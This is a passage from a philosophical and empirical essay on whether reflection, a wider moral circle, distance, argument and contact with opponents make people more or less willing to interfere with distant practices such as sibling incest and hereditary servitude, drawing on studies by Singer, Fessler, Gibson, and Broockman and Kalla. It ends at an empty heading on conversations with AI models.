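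That is a problem for people who expect reflection to dissolve the objection by exposing the disgust behind it. If the outsider objects mainly because he thinks that sex will ruin the siblings' relationship, explaining how disgust evolved doesn't address his concern. He needs evidence about how such couples fare, and hardly anyone has any. The testimony that the German Ethics Council gathered from half-siblings who had met as adults mostly describes harm caused by relatives and the law.

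### Losing an objection or finding a harm

When people cannot defend an objection, they often look for some harm the act might do. One of the children in the 1993 interviews, pressed to say why the woman should not clean with her flag, hesitantly suggested that it might block the drain. Adults do this with less hesitation. Haidt and colleagues cite experiments in which people refused juice that a cockroach had been in, explaining that cockroaches carry germs. They still refused when the researchers told them the cockroach was sterile, so germs were not the cause of their disgust.

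In communities where a moral complaint needs a victim, people who feel disgust have every reason to look for a harm that would justify it. Haidt and colleagues compare such condemnation to a murder charge, which requires a body, and say that people may find the harm or "plausibly" invent it. The outsider may sincerely report that he has overcome his disgust and now worries only about the weaker sibling.

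In the illustrative sum, the outsider after reflection put the chance of harm to the siblings at 0.1 and his disgust at 1, and the pressure to interfere was −0.6. Suppose that his disgust still falls to 1, but that in justifying himself he has come to put the chance of harm at 0.8. The pressure is then 0.8·1·4 + 1 + 1 − 3, or 2.2, and he wants to stop them. Even a government that followed Dworkin and ignored his disgust and his ideals would be left with 0.2, just enough to interfere, because ignoring disgust does not remove a belief about harm that grew out of it.

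Dworkin's demand for consistency helps somewhat in testing whether an objection is about harm. If the outsider cares about the health of the siblings' children, he should stop worrying when he learns that the couple is infertile. If he names a new harm each time someone answers the last one, harm is probably not his real objection. A person with full information would eventually run out of false claims. But someone could learn a great deal and still say "it will damage them in the end" or "it weakens the family", because it is never quite clear what would refute these claims.

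Not every harm that a disgusted person finds should be dismissed, though. People look harder at what disturbs them, and sometimes there is a victim. An older brother may have started pressuring his sister when she was fifteen, and an outsider who found their relationship repellent might be the first to ask about it. Whether he is right that she was harmed depends on what happened to her, not on his disgust.

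Alexander suggests a more honest way to keep one's disgust. He admits that he would be uneasy about touching HIV-infected blood even if he knew it was safe, and that if someone tried to make him eat it, he would invent a false medical reason rather than comply. But he would prefer to say that he is being silly and still refuse. An outsider who could say the same about the siblings would keep his disgust without needing to find anything wrong with them.

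## Whether a wider moral circle brings more objections to distant wrongs

Someone who is disgusted by the siblings may look for a victim and imagine one. With hereditary servitude, outsiders more often make the opposite mistake of giving real victims little weight, even if they know about them. In the illustrative sum, giving the servants full weight raised the pressure to interfere far more than better facts did. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that reasoning itself pushes people towards giving victims that weight.

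### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, compares beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator that "leads upward and out of sight". Thomas Hobbes once opened a copy of Euclid at a theorem he thought impossible, followed the proof back through earlier theorems, and found that he had to accept it. Singer thinks moral reasoning can also take people where they never meant to go:

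1. People who live in a group challenge one another's conduct. A woman who takes nuts that others have gathered, but lets nobody take hers, has to explain the difference.
2. The rest of the group must be able to accept her reason, so "it benefits me" won't do. She may say that great warriors deserve more nuts, but then she must accept fewer when her own fighting skills decline.
3. In arguing like this, she learns to treat her own interests, and those of her family and village, as some among many.
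4. Someone can now ask why her society's interests should count for more than another society's. "Because it is my society" is the kind of answer she has already rejected from individuals and families.
5. The same question arises about other species, and it stops only at beings that cannot feel anything.

Singer does set a final limit to the moral circle. When he imagines being a tree that is being cut down, he finds "a perfect blank", so he sees nothing to take into account. He thinks any narrower limit is unstable, because people can defend it only with a reason they have already rejected in other disputes.

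One of his examples is close to the servitude case. The Hebrew Bible forbids Israelites to treat an impoverished fellow Israelite as a slave, but lets them buy slaves from neighbouring nations and leave those slaves to their sons. An Israelite could recommend this rule to any other Israelite without asking for special treatment, but hardly to a Canaanite.

Step 4 is the weakest. A father who says that all fathers may put their own children first claims nothing that he denies to others, and Singer accepts special obligations of this kind within an impartial framework. A patriot can say the same about countries. Singer would ask the patriot why anyone should adopt his rule. If the patriot answers that everybody does better when people look after their own, he is counting everybody's interests equally and must drop the rule where it works badly. If he answers that loyalty is simply right, Singer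 thinks he is either expressing a preference, which deserves no more weight than anyone else's, or appealing to moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. In 1981 Singer found such truths too mysterious to believe in. But in his preface to the 2011 edition, he says he would now be more open to objective truth in ethics, which weakens this part of the argument because a duty of loyalty might be one of those truths.

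Singer, like Hare, counts a moral ideal as just one more preference. His "escalator of reason", which widens moral concern, would therefore strengthen the objection to servitude, because servitude has victims. Someone who thinks incest is wrong in itself would have only their own preference to weigh against those of the siblings.

Singer also limits his claim to what morality a group of reasoning beings could adopt together, and he treats what it is rational for one individual to do as a separate question. A man who has never wanted to justify himself to foreigners doesn't contradict himself by ignoring them. Reflection would widen his moral circle only if he cared about being able to defend his conduct to people outside his group.

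### New victims and new costs

Singer quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold on a scene from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus, home from Troy, hangs a dozen slave-girls of his household on a single rope because he suspects them of misbehaviour. Leopold points out that the Greeks of that time had ideas of right and wrong, which covered wives but not slave-girls. The girls were property, and people thought of disposing of property as a matter of expediency. Widening the moral circle to include the girls makes the hanging a wrong against twelve people.

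Adding anyone to the moral circle can have this effect. The outsider comes to object to people who are living exactly as they did before, possibly to a great many of them at once. If he starts to include animals, he will find something to object to in almost every community.

But a wider circle also includes the people an outsider would hurt by interfering. An embargo against the community that keeps hereditary servants, for example, would make cooks, children and shopkeepers poorer, and the servants would probably go hungry before their masters did. An outsider who gives people there a fifth of the weight he gives his neighbours will discount this suffering as well as the servants' oppression, which can make him careless about how he ends that oppression.

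The illustrative sum left this out by fixing the reasons for restraint, r, at 3. Suppose instead that r consists of a fixed 2 for general reasons, such as respect for other communities, plus w·k, where k is the harm the intervention would do to people there. As before, w is the weight the outsider gives them. The sum becomes:

pressure to interfere = w·(p·h − k) + d + i − 2

Three kinds of intervention give the results below when disgust is 0 and attachment to an ideal is 1, as in the earlier servitude example. The numbers are again invented.

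| Intervention | Harm done (k) | Before reflection (w = 0.2, p = 0.6) | Full weight only (w = 1, p = 0.6) | Full weight and better facts (w = 1, p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltering servants who escape | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Embargo | 5 | −0.8 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Invasion | 10 | −1.8 | −5 | −1.5 |

Giving people more weight raises the pressure to intervene only if the practice's expected harm, p·h, is greater than the harm of stopping it, k. It strengthens the case for sheltering runaways and, to a lesser extent, for the embargo. It weakens the case for invasion, even though the outsider's objection to the servitude grows from 2.2 to 7.

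The more the outsider cares about the siblings, the less he should want to separate them. After reflection, he puts the expected harm of their relationship at only 0.4, and separating them would almost certainly hurt them more than that. But someone whose concern extends to people not yet conceived might object to the siblings' having a child who could inherit a disease. That child would not have existed if they had refrained, so philosophers still disagree about whether they harm the child by having it.

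### What ethics professors think and eat

If Singer is right, people who reason about ethics for a living should have objections that others lack. Attitudes to eating meat offer a way to test this, because eating meat is common and many of the objections to it depend on including animals in the moral circle.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American professors about eating meat and seven other moral matters, from voting to keeping in touch with one's mother. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) reports answers from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013) gives the share of each group who thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, and his earlier post *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat* (2009) gives the share who said they had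 eaten it at their last evening meal. The researchers asked about one particular meal because they thought this would measure what people ate more accurately.

| Professors | Thought regularly eating mammals bad | Ate mammal meat at last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37.4% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33.0% |
| Other departments | 19% | 45.4% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to object to eating meat, but the difference in what the two groups had eaten was too small to distinguish from chance. In *Young Female Philosophers Must Feel Bad About All That Meat They Eat*, Schwitzgebel (2010) reports that 78% of those who never ate mammals thought it bad to do so, compared with 32% of those who sometimes did. Among the meat-eaters, though, people who thought it somewhat bad seemed to eat about as much meat as people who didn't.

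Reflection may give people new objections without changing much of what they do. An outsider could come to think servitude is abominable and still buy the cheap cloth the servants weave. Randy Cohen, who wrote a newspaper column on ethics for years, said the work had made him "acutely aware" of his own transgressions but had not made him better.

The survey can't show that studying ethics caused the objections. People who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists. Philosophers who work on other subjects also objected much more than professors outside philosophy, perhaps because they had heard the arguments or because philosophy attracts people of a certain age, class and politics.

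### Teaching the argument

Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested cause and effect directly in an experiment published in 2020. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

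The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the lesson, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The change was small, but students could not have produced it by telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

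The same three researchers later repeated the lesson with 730 students, who all read James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism". Half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37% before the lesson to 54% a few days after it. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers had, meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases. It did not fall in a comparison group.

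The film had no detectable effect on opinions, though it may have affected purchases. This is a little surprising if, as Hare believed, vividly picturing suffering is what changes a person's judgment. The result fits Singer's account better, since he thinks judgments change mostly through argument. But the students who saw no film may have pictured the farms well enough from reading and talking about them.

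These experiments are the best evidence that moral argument can create objections to a common practice. But no students in either study read the best case for caring less about animals, so we don't know whether an hour spent on that case would have moved opinion as far in the other direction. The researchers also didn't ask whether the students now wanted to stop other people from eating meat.

### How far people's circles reach now

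Reflection starts from very different places in different people. To measure how different, the psychologist Charlie Crimston and colleagues published the Moral Expansiveness Scale in 2016. It lists 30 beings and things in ten groups, including family and friends, foreigners, stigmatized people, criminals, intelligent animals, simpler animals, plants and landscapes. Respondents place each one in one of four zones:

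- The inner circle (3 points) is for those who deserve the highest concern, and for whose welfare the respondent feels personally responsible.
- The outer circle (2 points) is for those who deserve moderate concern, with much less personal responsibility.
- The fringes (1 point) are for those who deserve minimal concern.
- Outside the boundary (0 points) is for those about whom moral concern would make no sense.

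Scores range from 0 to 90. Someone who gives full concern to nine people and none to anyone else scores 27, as does someone who gives moderate concern to thirteen beings and minimal concern to one more. These two people would object to quite different practices, so you can't tell from the total which practices a person would object to. In six studies, Crimston and colleagues found that people with higher scores were more willing to volunteer and to put humanitarian and environmental causes before their own or their country's interests, even after allowing for differences in empathy and several other traits.

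In 2019 Adam Waytz and colleagues reported that conservatives directed more of their concern towards family and nation, while liberals directed more towards humanity and other living things. In 2023 Kelly Kirkland and colleagues compared 36 countries and found smaller moral circles among people who trusted others less, who thought their society was breaking down, or who believed that inequality was high. People who feel threatened may have little concern to spare. If so, idealizing a person in a way that made him feel secure might widen his circle without giving him any new argument.

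The picture of a single moral circle is also misleading. Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos showed in 2021 that some people value animals and nature above humans from disliked or unfamiliar groups. Such a person might care intensely about the forest around a distant community but little about the servants who clear it.

A 2009 experiment by Simon Laham raises a problem for predicting what people would think on reflection. Laham gave participants a list of beings and asked some to choose which to include in their moral circle and others which to exclude. The tasks are logically equivalent, but participants who chose whom to exclude ended up with larger circles and later rated outsiders as more worthy of moral treatment. An AI that asked people whom they wanted to add might therefore extrapolate a smaller circle than one that asked whom they would leave out. A person with perfect self-knowledge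 would notice this effect, but that would not tell him which circle was really his.

### Does distance weaken condemnation?

Even an outsider who gives full weight to strangers in principle may feel less strongly about a wrong on the other side of the world. The anthropologist Daniel Fessler and colleagues tested this in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015) with people in California, a village in Ukraine and five small-scale societies, including the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon and islanders in Fiji. Participants heard about seven harmful acts, such as a man beating his wife without provocation, and rated each on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". On average, about 95% of participants rated an act as bad or extremely bad. The researchers then asked them to rate each act again, supposing it had happened long ago, it had happened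 far away, or a local authority had said it was all right.

In all seven societies, these changes made people's judgments milder on average. Fessler and colleagues call this moral parochialism and explain it by the risks and benefits of condemning people. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, a later test in Seoul and Los Angeles, sets out the reasoning. Condemning a wrongdoer risks retaliation from him and his allies, but it may also deter attacks on the critic and his friends and earn the critic a reputation as a good partner. Most of these benefits depend on neighbours seeing what the critic does, so evolution would have given people stronger feelings about local wrongs.

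Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the same data and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted the people who stopped condemning an act when they imagined it happening far away, and found few. Depending on the society, people still judged the act bad or extremely bad in 83% to 98% of their answers, and did not soften their judgement at all in 57% to 82%.

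Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, replied that they had predicted only that distant wrongs would trouble people less, not that people would approve of them. Averaged over the societies, more than eleven times as many people lowered their condemnation of far-away acts as raised it. When they sorted the answers into two categories, wrong and not wrong, parochialism still appeared in six of the seven societies. They also argued that short, imaginary stories probably understate the effect, much as people's reactions to a rubber snake would understate their fear of real ones.

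The eleven-to-one ratio is less striking than it seems, because anyone who began with "extremely bad" could only move down. Piazza and Sousa, who counted differently, found that among answers that still condemned the act, 16% became milder and 10% became harsher, averaged over all three kinds of change. But the two teams disagree more about what would count as parochial than about the facts. With distance, a fair number of people judge serious injustice somewhat less harshly, but very few become indifferent to it.

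That contrasts with how people judge unusual but harmless acts in other countries. The Philadelphia students whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed were far less likely to condemn a foreign custom of siblings kissing than to want someone to stop one such pair. The studies are not strictly comparable, since the students were judging a whole country's custom, and the kissing had no obvious victim. But they suggest that people who object to both servitude and siblings kissing would be much more likely to keep objecting to servitude when it happens abroad.

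### A claim that distance makes people harsher

Psychologists have also argued that distance makes people harsher. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, reported that people judged immoral acts as worse when the acts were psychologically distant, for example imagined as happening next year instead of tomorrow. They explained this with construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. Someone considering a remote act would see the broken principle and overlook the extenuating details. If that were right, outsiders would tend to judge the siblings more rigidly than the neighbours who know them would.

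Gong and Medin (2012) soon challenged this finding in *Construal levels and moral judgment*. They used the same kind of stories but prompted people directly to think abstractly or concretely, and concrete thinking led to harsher judgments. Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić then tried to settle the dispute with four experiments in Belgrade, using materials from both teams. They reported three different outcomes in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* (2014).

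In an experiment with 116 students, setting acts the next day or the next year made no difference to how wrong the students judged them. They read versions of the Julie and Mark, dead-dog and flag stories and rated the acts from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable). The average was −2.44 for acts set the next day and −2.32 for acts set the next year. The story about Julie and Mark, who are siblings, averaged about −3.9 overall, while the flag story got a slightly favourable rating.

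Social distance did have the effect that Eyal and colleagues predicted. Students who judged acts from another person's point of view rated them more wrong (3.91 out of 5) than students who judged from their own (3.47). But the other person was somebody they knew, so this result is weak evidence about strangers in a remote country. Žeželj and Jokić instead prompted some students to think abstractly, by asking why they should look after their health, and others to think concretely, by asking how. Concrete thinking again made students harsher. None of the four experiments varied how far away the act took place.

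In a 2014 comment on the replication, the original team also referred to a lack of consistent effects of distance in time. A separate experiment, in *Construal level and free will beliefs shape perceptions* (2015), found that people near to or far from a wrongdoer did not differ in how harshly they judged him overall, but those far away gave more weight to his ultimate aims.

Later tests have cast doubt on the underlying theory that distance makes people think more abstractly. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. For distance in space, the original study had found a difference of 0.55 standard deviations, but the new one found 0.04, which could easily be chance. A conference report, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), describes attempts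 to repeat 20 randomly chosen studies of the theory, 19 of which failed. These projects did not test moral judgment alone, but they remove most of the reason to expect distance to make it harsher. Fessler and colleagues' finding that distance modestly softens moral judgment is more dependable.

### Would a reflective person keep the discount?

Someone who learned why distant wrongs trouble him less might be embarrassed by the explanation. If Fessler and colleagues are right, his feelings depend on what he would gain or lose by condemning people, not on how badly the victim suffers, which doesn't change with distance. This is a debunking argument like the one against disgust, and it has the same limit, because someone who believes he owes more to his own people can accept the explanation and keep his belief.

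Singer has argued against this kind of loyalty too. In *Outsiders*, an essay on obligations beyond national borders, he notes that thinkers in many times and places have found it obvious that people owe more to members of their own race or religion. Contemporary ethicists generally don't, and they don't accept the strength of the old intuition as a reason to believe it. Singer concludes that a strong intuition isn't enough to justify favouring fellow citizens either. This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that such favouritism is unjustified. Fellow citizens share institutions, pay for one another's schools and obey laws they make together, and these ties might justify special obligations in a way that skin colour cannot.

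A better defence of the discount separates how wrong an act is from whose business it is. A reflective person might think a distant beating exactly as wrong as one next door, but still think he has more reason to act next door. He knows the neighbours and is less likely to misjudge the situation, he can see whether his help is working, and perhaps no one else will act if he doesn't. In the illustrative sum, these considerations belong in p, the probability of harm, and r, the reasons for restraint, and give him no reason to reduce w, the weight of the victims.

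Moving the discount from w to r changes the objection a good deal but may not change the outsider's behaviour. Before reflection, he cares little about the servitude because the servants are far away. Afterwards, he thinks it is a grave wrong but does not intervene because he fears making things worse. In Forst's terms, he has gone from something near indifference to toleration.

Practical reasons of this sort stop applying when circumstances change. Singer (1997), in *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, notes that nobody in the Roman Empire could help the victims of a flood or massacre on the other side of the globe, because the victims were dead before anyone heard of them. An airliner from London now crosses the width of that empire before it is halfway to Singapore. If distance mattered only because people were ignorant and powerless, it should matter less as they learn more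 and can do more. The AI in Yudkowsky's proposal would know more and be able to do more than people can, so an objection that ordinary caution had kept harmless could become a reason for it to act.

### Reasons to expect a smaller circle

Singer's account suggests that the moral circle mostly grows. Gwern Branwen's essay "The Narrowing Circle" disputes this. Branwen argues that people who describe an expanding circle count every new member as progress and overlook those who have been expelled. Gods, spirits and dead ancestors were once central to moral life, but many modern people give them no weight. Branwen also counts fetuses, prisoners and graves among the excluded. People who have dropped such beings from the circle seldom notice a loss, because they think there was nobody there to care about.

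Many of these exclusions rest on a change of factual belief, so they matter for idealized reflection. Suppose someone objects to the siblings' relationship because he believes it offends the ancestors. If he learned that the dead cannot take offence, he would stop believing that the relationship had victims and would drop his objection. Better information can therefore shrink the moral circle and make a person object less. But someone who learned that the dead do observe the living would have to count millions more victims.

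Prisoners and fetuses are harder cases for Singer. Prisoners can certainly suffer, so someone who has stopped caring about them has not corrected an error about what exists. People disagree about when fetuses begin to be able to feel, and about whether that ability is the right test. Some describe wider access to abortion as extending concern to women, others describe it as excluding the unborn, and both would say that careful reflection supports them.

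Some people who take extrapolated volition seriously think that many of their friends would, on reflection, want a smaller moral circle than they have now. In an online discussion, one participant argued that nobody has a moral obligation to widen their circle, since any such obligation would have to come from values they already hold. He compared deliberately changing those values to taking a pill that turns a person into a murderer. Another participant agreed that people might well choose differently if they heard the arguments against expansion before the arguments for it. Laham's experiment gives that objection some support, since the wording of the task alone changed the result.

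Another argument in the same discussion was that people have something more like a moral cone than a circle. They always cared a little about strangers, but they cared more about their friends, and they had resources to spare for strangers only once their friends were comfortable. If so, wealth reveals weak preferences that people already had, and a wider circle in rich countries is no evidence that anyone's values have changed. On this view, people might show a good deal of concern for distant strangers in a future of plenty, but they would set it aside whenever acting on it required a large sacrifice.

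Singer has evidence that concern for strangers is sincere. When he wrote, more than a million people a year were giving blood to Britain's transfusion service, without payment and without learning who received it. Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they had started, and fewer than 2% gave a self-interested reason. But giving blood takes an hour and leaves a sore arm, and even weak concern for strangers could explain a sacrifice that small.

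The most uncompromising participant in the online discussion had already let his moral circle shrink. He had once cared about animals and future generations, but now cared only about himself and people whose choices had benefited him. He considered this a great improvement, and said that advocates of wide concern were burdening people like him with taxes and regulations. Others answered that children would go on dying of malaria whether or not he cared, and that they didn't want to stop caring. No fact that either side mentioned would have changed the other's mind. If his values survived further reflection, he would leave the servants in servitude and would not interfere with the siblings, but he would not be tolerating either case because he would object to neither.

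## What argument and contact with opponents do to intolerance

In the online discussion, the man who cared only about people whose choices had benefited him kept his view after several people argued against him. Yudkowsky hopes for more from extrapolated people, who "had grown up farther together" and would have spent years among people they object to. Nobody can run that experiment, but political scientists and psychologists have run many smaller ones, in which people argue with an interviewer for a few minutes or with strangers for a weekend. Some of these made people more tolerant, and others made them less tolerant.

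### Talking people into tolerance and out of it

Political scientists often study tolerance by asking people which group they like least, and then whether its members should be free to hold rallies, make speeches or run for office. This method is closer to Forst's idea of toleration than asking people how warmly they feel toward a group.

In *Tolerance Judgments and Contemporary Information*, a chapter of *With Malice toward Some*, Marcus, Sullivan and colleagues (1995) treat a person's character and principles as setting limits on their tolerance, with current information making the difference within those limits. In their experiments, a single encounter with threatening information about a disliked group made people noticeably less tolerant, but information that the group might gain power had no effect. Merola, in *Strangers in Your Town*, suspected that Americans hadn't believed a fringe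 group could win power nationally. When she instead described a group gaining ground in one town, people became less willing to grant it full liberties. Her real-life example is an Islamic centre in Murfreesboro, Tennessee, which had run a small mosque for over two decades without incident. Protests, lawsuits and an alleged arson followed when it got permission to build a large one.

Learning accurate information can therefore make people less tolerant. An outsider who leaves the siblings alone because he thinks such couples are rare might stop doing so if he learned that their numbers were growing.

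Stopping to think doesn't reliably help either. Kuklinski, Riggle and colleagues (1991), in *The Cognitive and Affective Bases of Political Tolerance Judgments*, found that people's answers mostly followed their gut reaction to the group, and that deliberation tended to make them less tolerant. They explain that thinking about consequences brings several democratic values to mind, some of which conflict with tolerance. Someone who thinks hard about a march by a group he hates will remember free speech, but also public order and the people the marchers want to frighten.

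In 1996 the political scientist James Gibson gave Russians a chance for what he called a "sober second thought". Interviewers described Moscow refusing to put a group the respondent disliked on the ballot for parliamentary elections, and asked whether the respondent supported the refusal. They then gave three arguments for the opposite answer, with a chance to switch after each. According to Wikisum's *Gibson*, an anonymous set of study notes on the experiment, the share giving intolerant answers fell from about 67% to 50%, and the share giving tolerant answers fell from about 23% to 13%. The arguments moved a quarter of the intolerant and more than two-fifths of the tolerant.

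The table shows what those rates imply for the whole population, if everyone who gives up one answer takes the other.

| What people hear | Intolerant | Undecided | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| Only the case for tolerance | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Only the case against tolerance | 77% | 10% | 13% |
| Each side hears the case against its own view | 60% | 10% | 30% |

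Tolerant people were more easily persuaded to switch sides, but the last row still shows a net gain in tolerance because many more Russians started out intolerant. In a population that started out evenly divided, the same rates of switching would reduce tolerance.

Gibson found that people who felt threatened by a group were harder to talk out of intolerance and easier to talk out of tolerance. Even strong supporters of tolerance could be talked out of it, partly because they also held other democratic values that could override it.

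Verkuyten, Yogeeswaran and Adelman (2023), in *Testing the Asymmetry Hypothesis of Tolerance*, reported a more discouraging result from a representative sample of about 546 Dutch people. Participants chose their least-liked group from a list of 15 mainstream groups and said whether it should be free to hold demonstrations, hand out leaflets and the like. The researchers then asked the tolerant participants to consider the importance of public order, and the intolerant ones to consider freedom of speech. Afterwards, participants rated how inclined they were to change their position on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no change and lower numbers meant becoming less accepting. The tolerant averaged 3.80 and the intolerant 3.44, so considering free speech seems to have made intolerant people less accepting rather than more.

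I would be a mistake to lean heavily on those numbers.

The typical participant spent 48 seconds on the exercise, and nobody checked later whether any change had lasted. There was also no comparison group that heard no argument. Some intolerant participants may just have been repeating that they disliked the group.

Tolerance also looks less fragile when compared with the opinions measured in ordinary polls. Marshall's *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (2018) collected 287 counterarguments that American pollsters had put to people since 1973, mostly about subjects such as health care and wars. On average, 38% of people abandoned their first answer. Gibson needed three counterarguments to move 43% of the tolerant Russians, so their tolerance was apparently no weaker than Americans' opinions on such subjects. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that Gibson's results are unusual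 in how firmly the intolerant kept their views. Marshall also found more switching in online polls and among people who had already faced other counterarguments, so some of the switching probably reflects the strain of being questioned.

Other Dutch experiments did make people more tolerant. In *Deliberative Thinking Increases Tolerance of Minority Group Practices*, Verkuyten, Schlette and colleagues (2023) asked people to deliberate over practical or principled reasons for accepting contested minority practices. In three studies with 1,811 people, both kinds of reason increased tolerance. The same team had earlier reported, in *With rhyme and reason* (2022), that asking people to come up with arguments for Muslim or Orthodox Protestant practices they disapproved of also made them more tolerant.

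The instructions probably explain much of the contradiction. People became more tolerant when they looked for reasons to accept a practice, and less tolerant when they thought about its consequences or when a researcher reminded them of a value they had ranked second. Idealized reflection would have to include all of these considerations at once, which none of the experiments came close to doing.

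### Groups that agree and groups that don't

People who object to how others live mostly discuss it with friends who object too. When the members of a group lean one way, discussion tends to push them further that way, which psychologists call group polarization. *The Deliberative Citizen* (Mendelberg 2002), a review of research on small groups, describes the finding as robust.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman (2000) tested how deliberation changes judgments about punishment, using some 3,000 people eligible for jury service in about 500 mock juries of six. Each juror considered a personal injury case alone, rated how severely the defendant deserved punishment, and named a sum in punitive damages. Then the jury had to agree. Juries became more lenient or more severe, depending on which way they already leaned, but the awards mostly went up. In 27% of the juries, the agreed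 award matched or exceeded the highest sum any member had named beforehand.

Five years later Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups, each from a single city, briefly discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In anonymous answers afterwards, the people from Boulder were more liberal than before and the people from Colorado Springs more conservative, so the gap between them widened. Members of each group also agreed more with one another. Of the three subjects, civil unions are closest to the siblings' case, since opponents mostly object to how other people live among themselves.

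Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people want to compare well with the rest of their group, so those who turn out to be less committed than average try to catch up. The other is that members of a group that leans one way mostly offer arguments for that side, so they hear new reasons for what they already thought.

The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polls work against both. For America in One Room, in September 2019, researchers brought 523 registered voters, recruited to resemble the American electorate, to Texas for a long weekend. They read balanced briefings, talked in mixed groups with a moderator, questioned experts from both sides and answered the final questionnaire in private. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less keen on some expensive social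 programmes. Each party's supporters also came to feel considerably warmer towards the other's. A year later the participants were still more politically engaged than a control group, but we can't tell from this whether their views on immigrants had lasted.

A deliberative poll combines several parts, so it is hard to know which of them matter. Mendelberg describes an experiment by Samuel Gaertner and colleagues (1999) that separated some of them. They formed teams of three Democrats and teams of three Republicans, and asked each pair of opposing teams how to reduce the federal deficit. Some pairs debated until they reached a consensus, some only took turns reporting their conclusions, and some sat in the same room without talking to each other. Full debate reduced bias against the other team the most, but taking turns worked almost as well. People may therefore have warmed to one another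 mainly because they met and listened, and exchanging reasons may have added little.

The effect of talking also depends on who talks to whom. Mendelberg cites an analysis of over 100 experiments using games where each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better by cooperating. Talking face to face raised cooperation by 40 to 45 percentage points. When two groups compete, talk between them makes them cooperate more with each other, while talk within each group makes its members cooperate more against the other side.

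Mendelberg reports that bringing together groups of very unequal size may also increase conflict, because members of the smaller group become more conscious of belonging to it. Couples like the siblings would be the smaller group in almost any gathering. Growing up together with everyone else might expose them to far more disapproval than they would face in their distant community.

### Meeting the people one objects to

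In 2015 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped discredit a celebrated study of political canvassing whose data appeared to be invented. The next year they published their own experiment, in which canvassers in Miami spent about ten minutes talking with voters about transgender people. The canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. A comparison group talked about recycling instead. Broockman and Kalla (2016) summarized the result as one voter in ten shifting their attitude towards transgender people, with the change lasting three months. Canvassers who weren't transgender were also effective, so voters did not need to meet a member of the group.

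In 2020, Kalla and Broockman followed this with the publication of three larger experiments, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. Conversations that used only arguments had no effect on attitudes to immigrants. When canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, hostility fell and stayed lower for at least four months. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a person at the median past about 3% of the population.

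The ethics classes on eating meat gave almost the opposite result. Argument changed students' opinions, and a vivid film had no detectable further effect. The reason may be that students in a seminar expect to follow an argument where it leads, while a voter on his own doorstep may expect to defend himself. That is a guess, but if it is right, the same argument can work or fail depending on whether people feel they are losing by listening to it.

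Longer contact changes behaviour too, though not always towards strangers. In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa (2020) assigned Christian amateur footballers who had fled Islamic State to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Months later, players from the mixed teams were more likely than the others to train with Muslims, but no more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul. An outsider who made friends with one sibling couple might likewise make an exception for them and still object to other such couples.

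Contact may leave objections to a group's practices in place even if it reduces prejudice against the group. *Toleration and prejudice‐reduction* (Verkuyten, Yogeeswaran and Adelman, 2019) points out that research on reducing prejudice does not deal with practices that people consider incompatible with their own. *The social psychology of intergroup tolerance and intolerance* (2022) reviews a study of 3,712 Germans and Dutch people. About a third felt positively towards Muslims and supported their equal rights, but criticized what they saw as unequal treatment of women. One covert test found no hidden dislike of Muslims among these critics, though another suggested that 36% of them felt negatively about veils in public. In separate Dutch surveys, people who objected to some Muslim practices but not others tended to think in more sophisticated ways and to do more to oppose discrimination.

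Years of friendly contact would give people who object on moral principle little reason to drop their objections. An outsider who came to know masters and servants in a society where servants may not leave might grow fond of both and still think the servants should be free to go. In *The Psychology of Intolerance*, Verkuyten, Adelman and Yogeeswaran (2020) use "deliberative intolerance" to mean interfering with a practice because it violates a moral principle, and they distinguish this from intolerance that comes from antipathy or an unreflective reaction. Contact seems best suited to reducing antipathy.

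### Conversations with AI models

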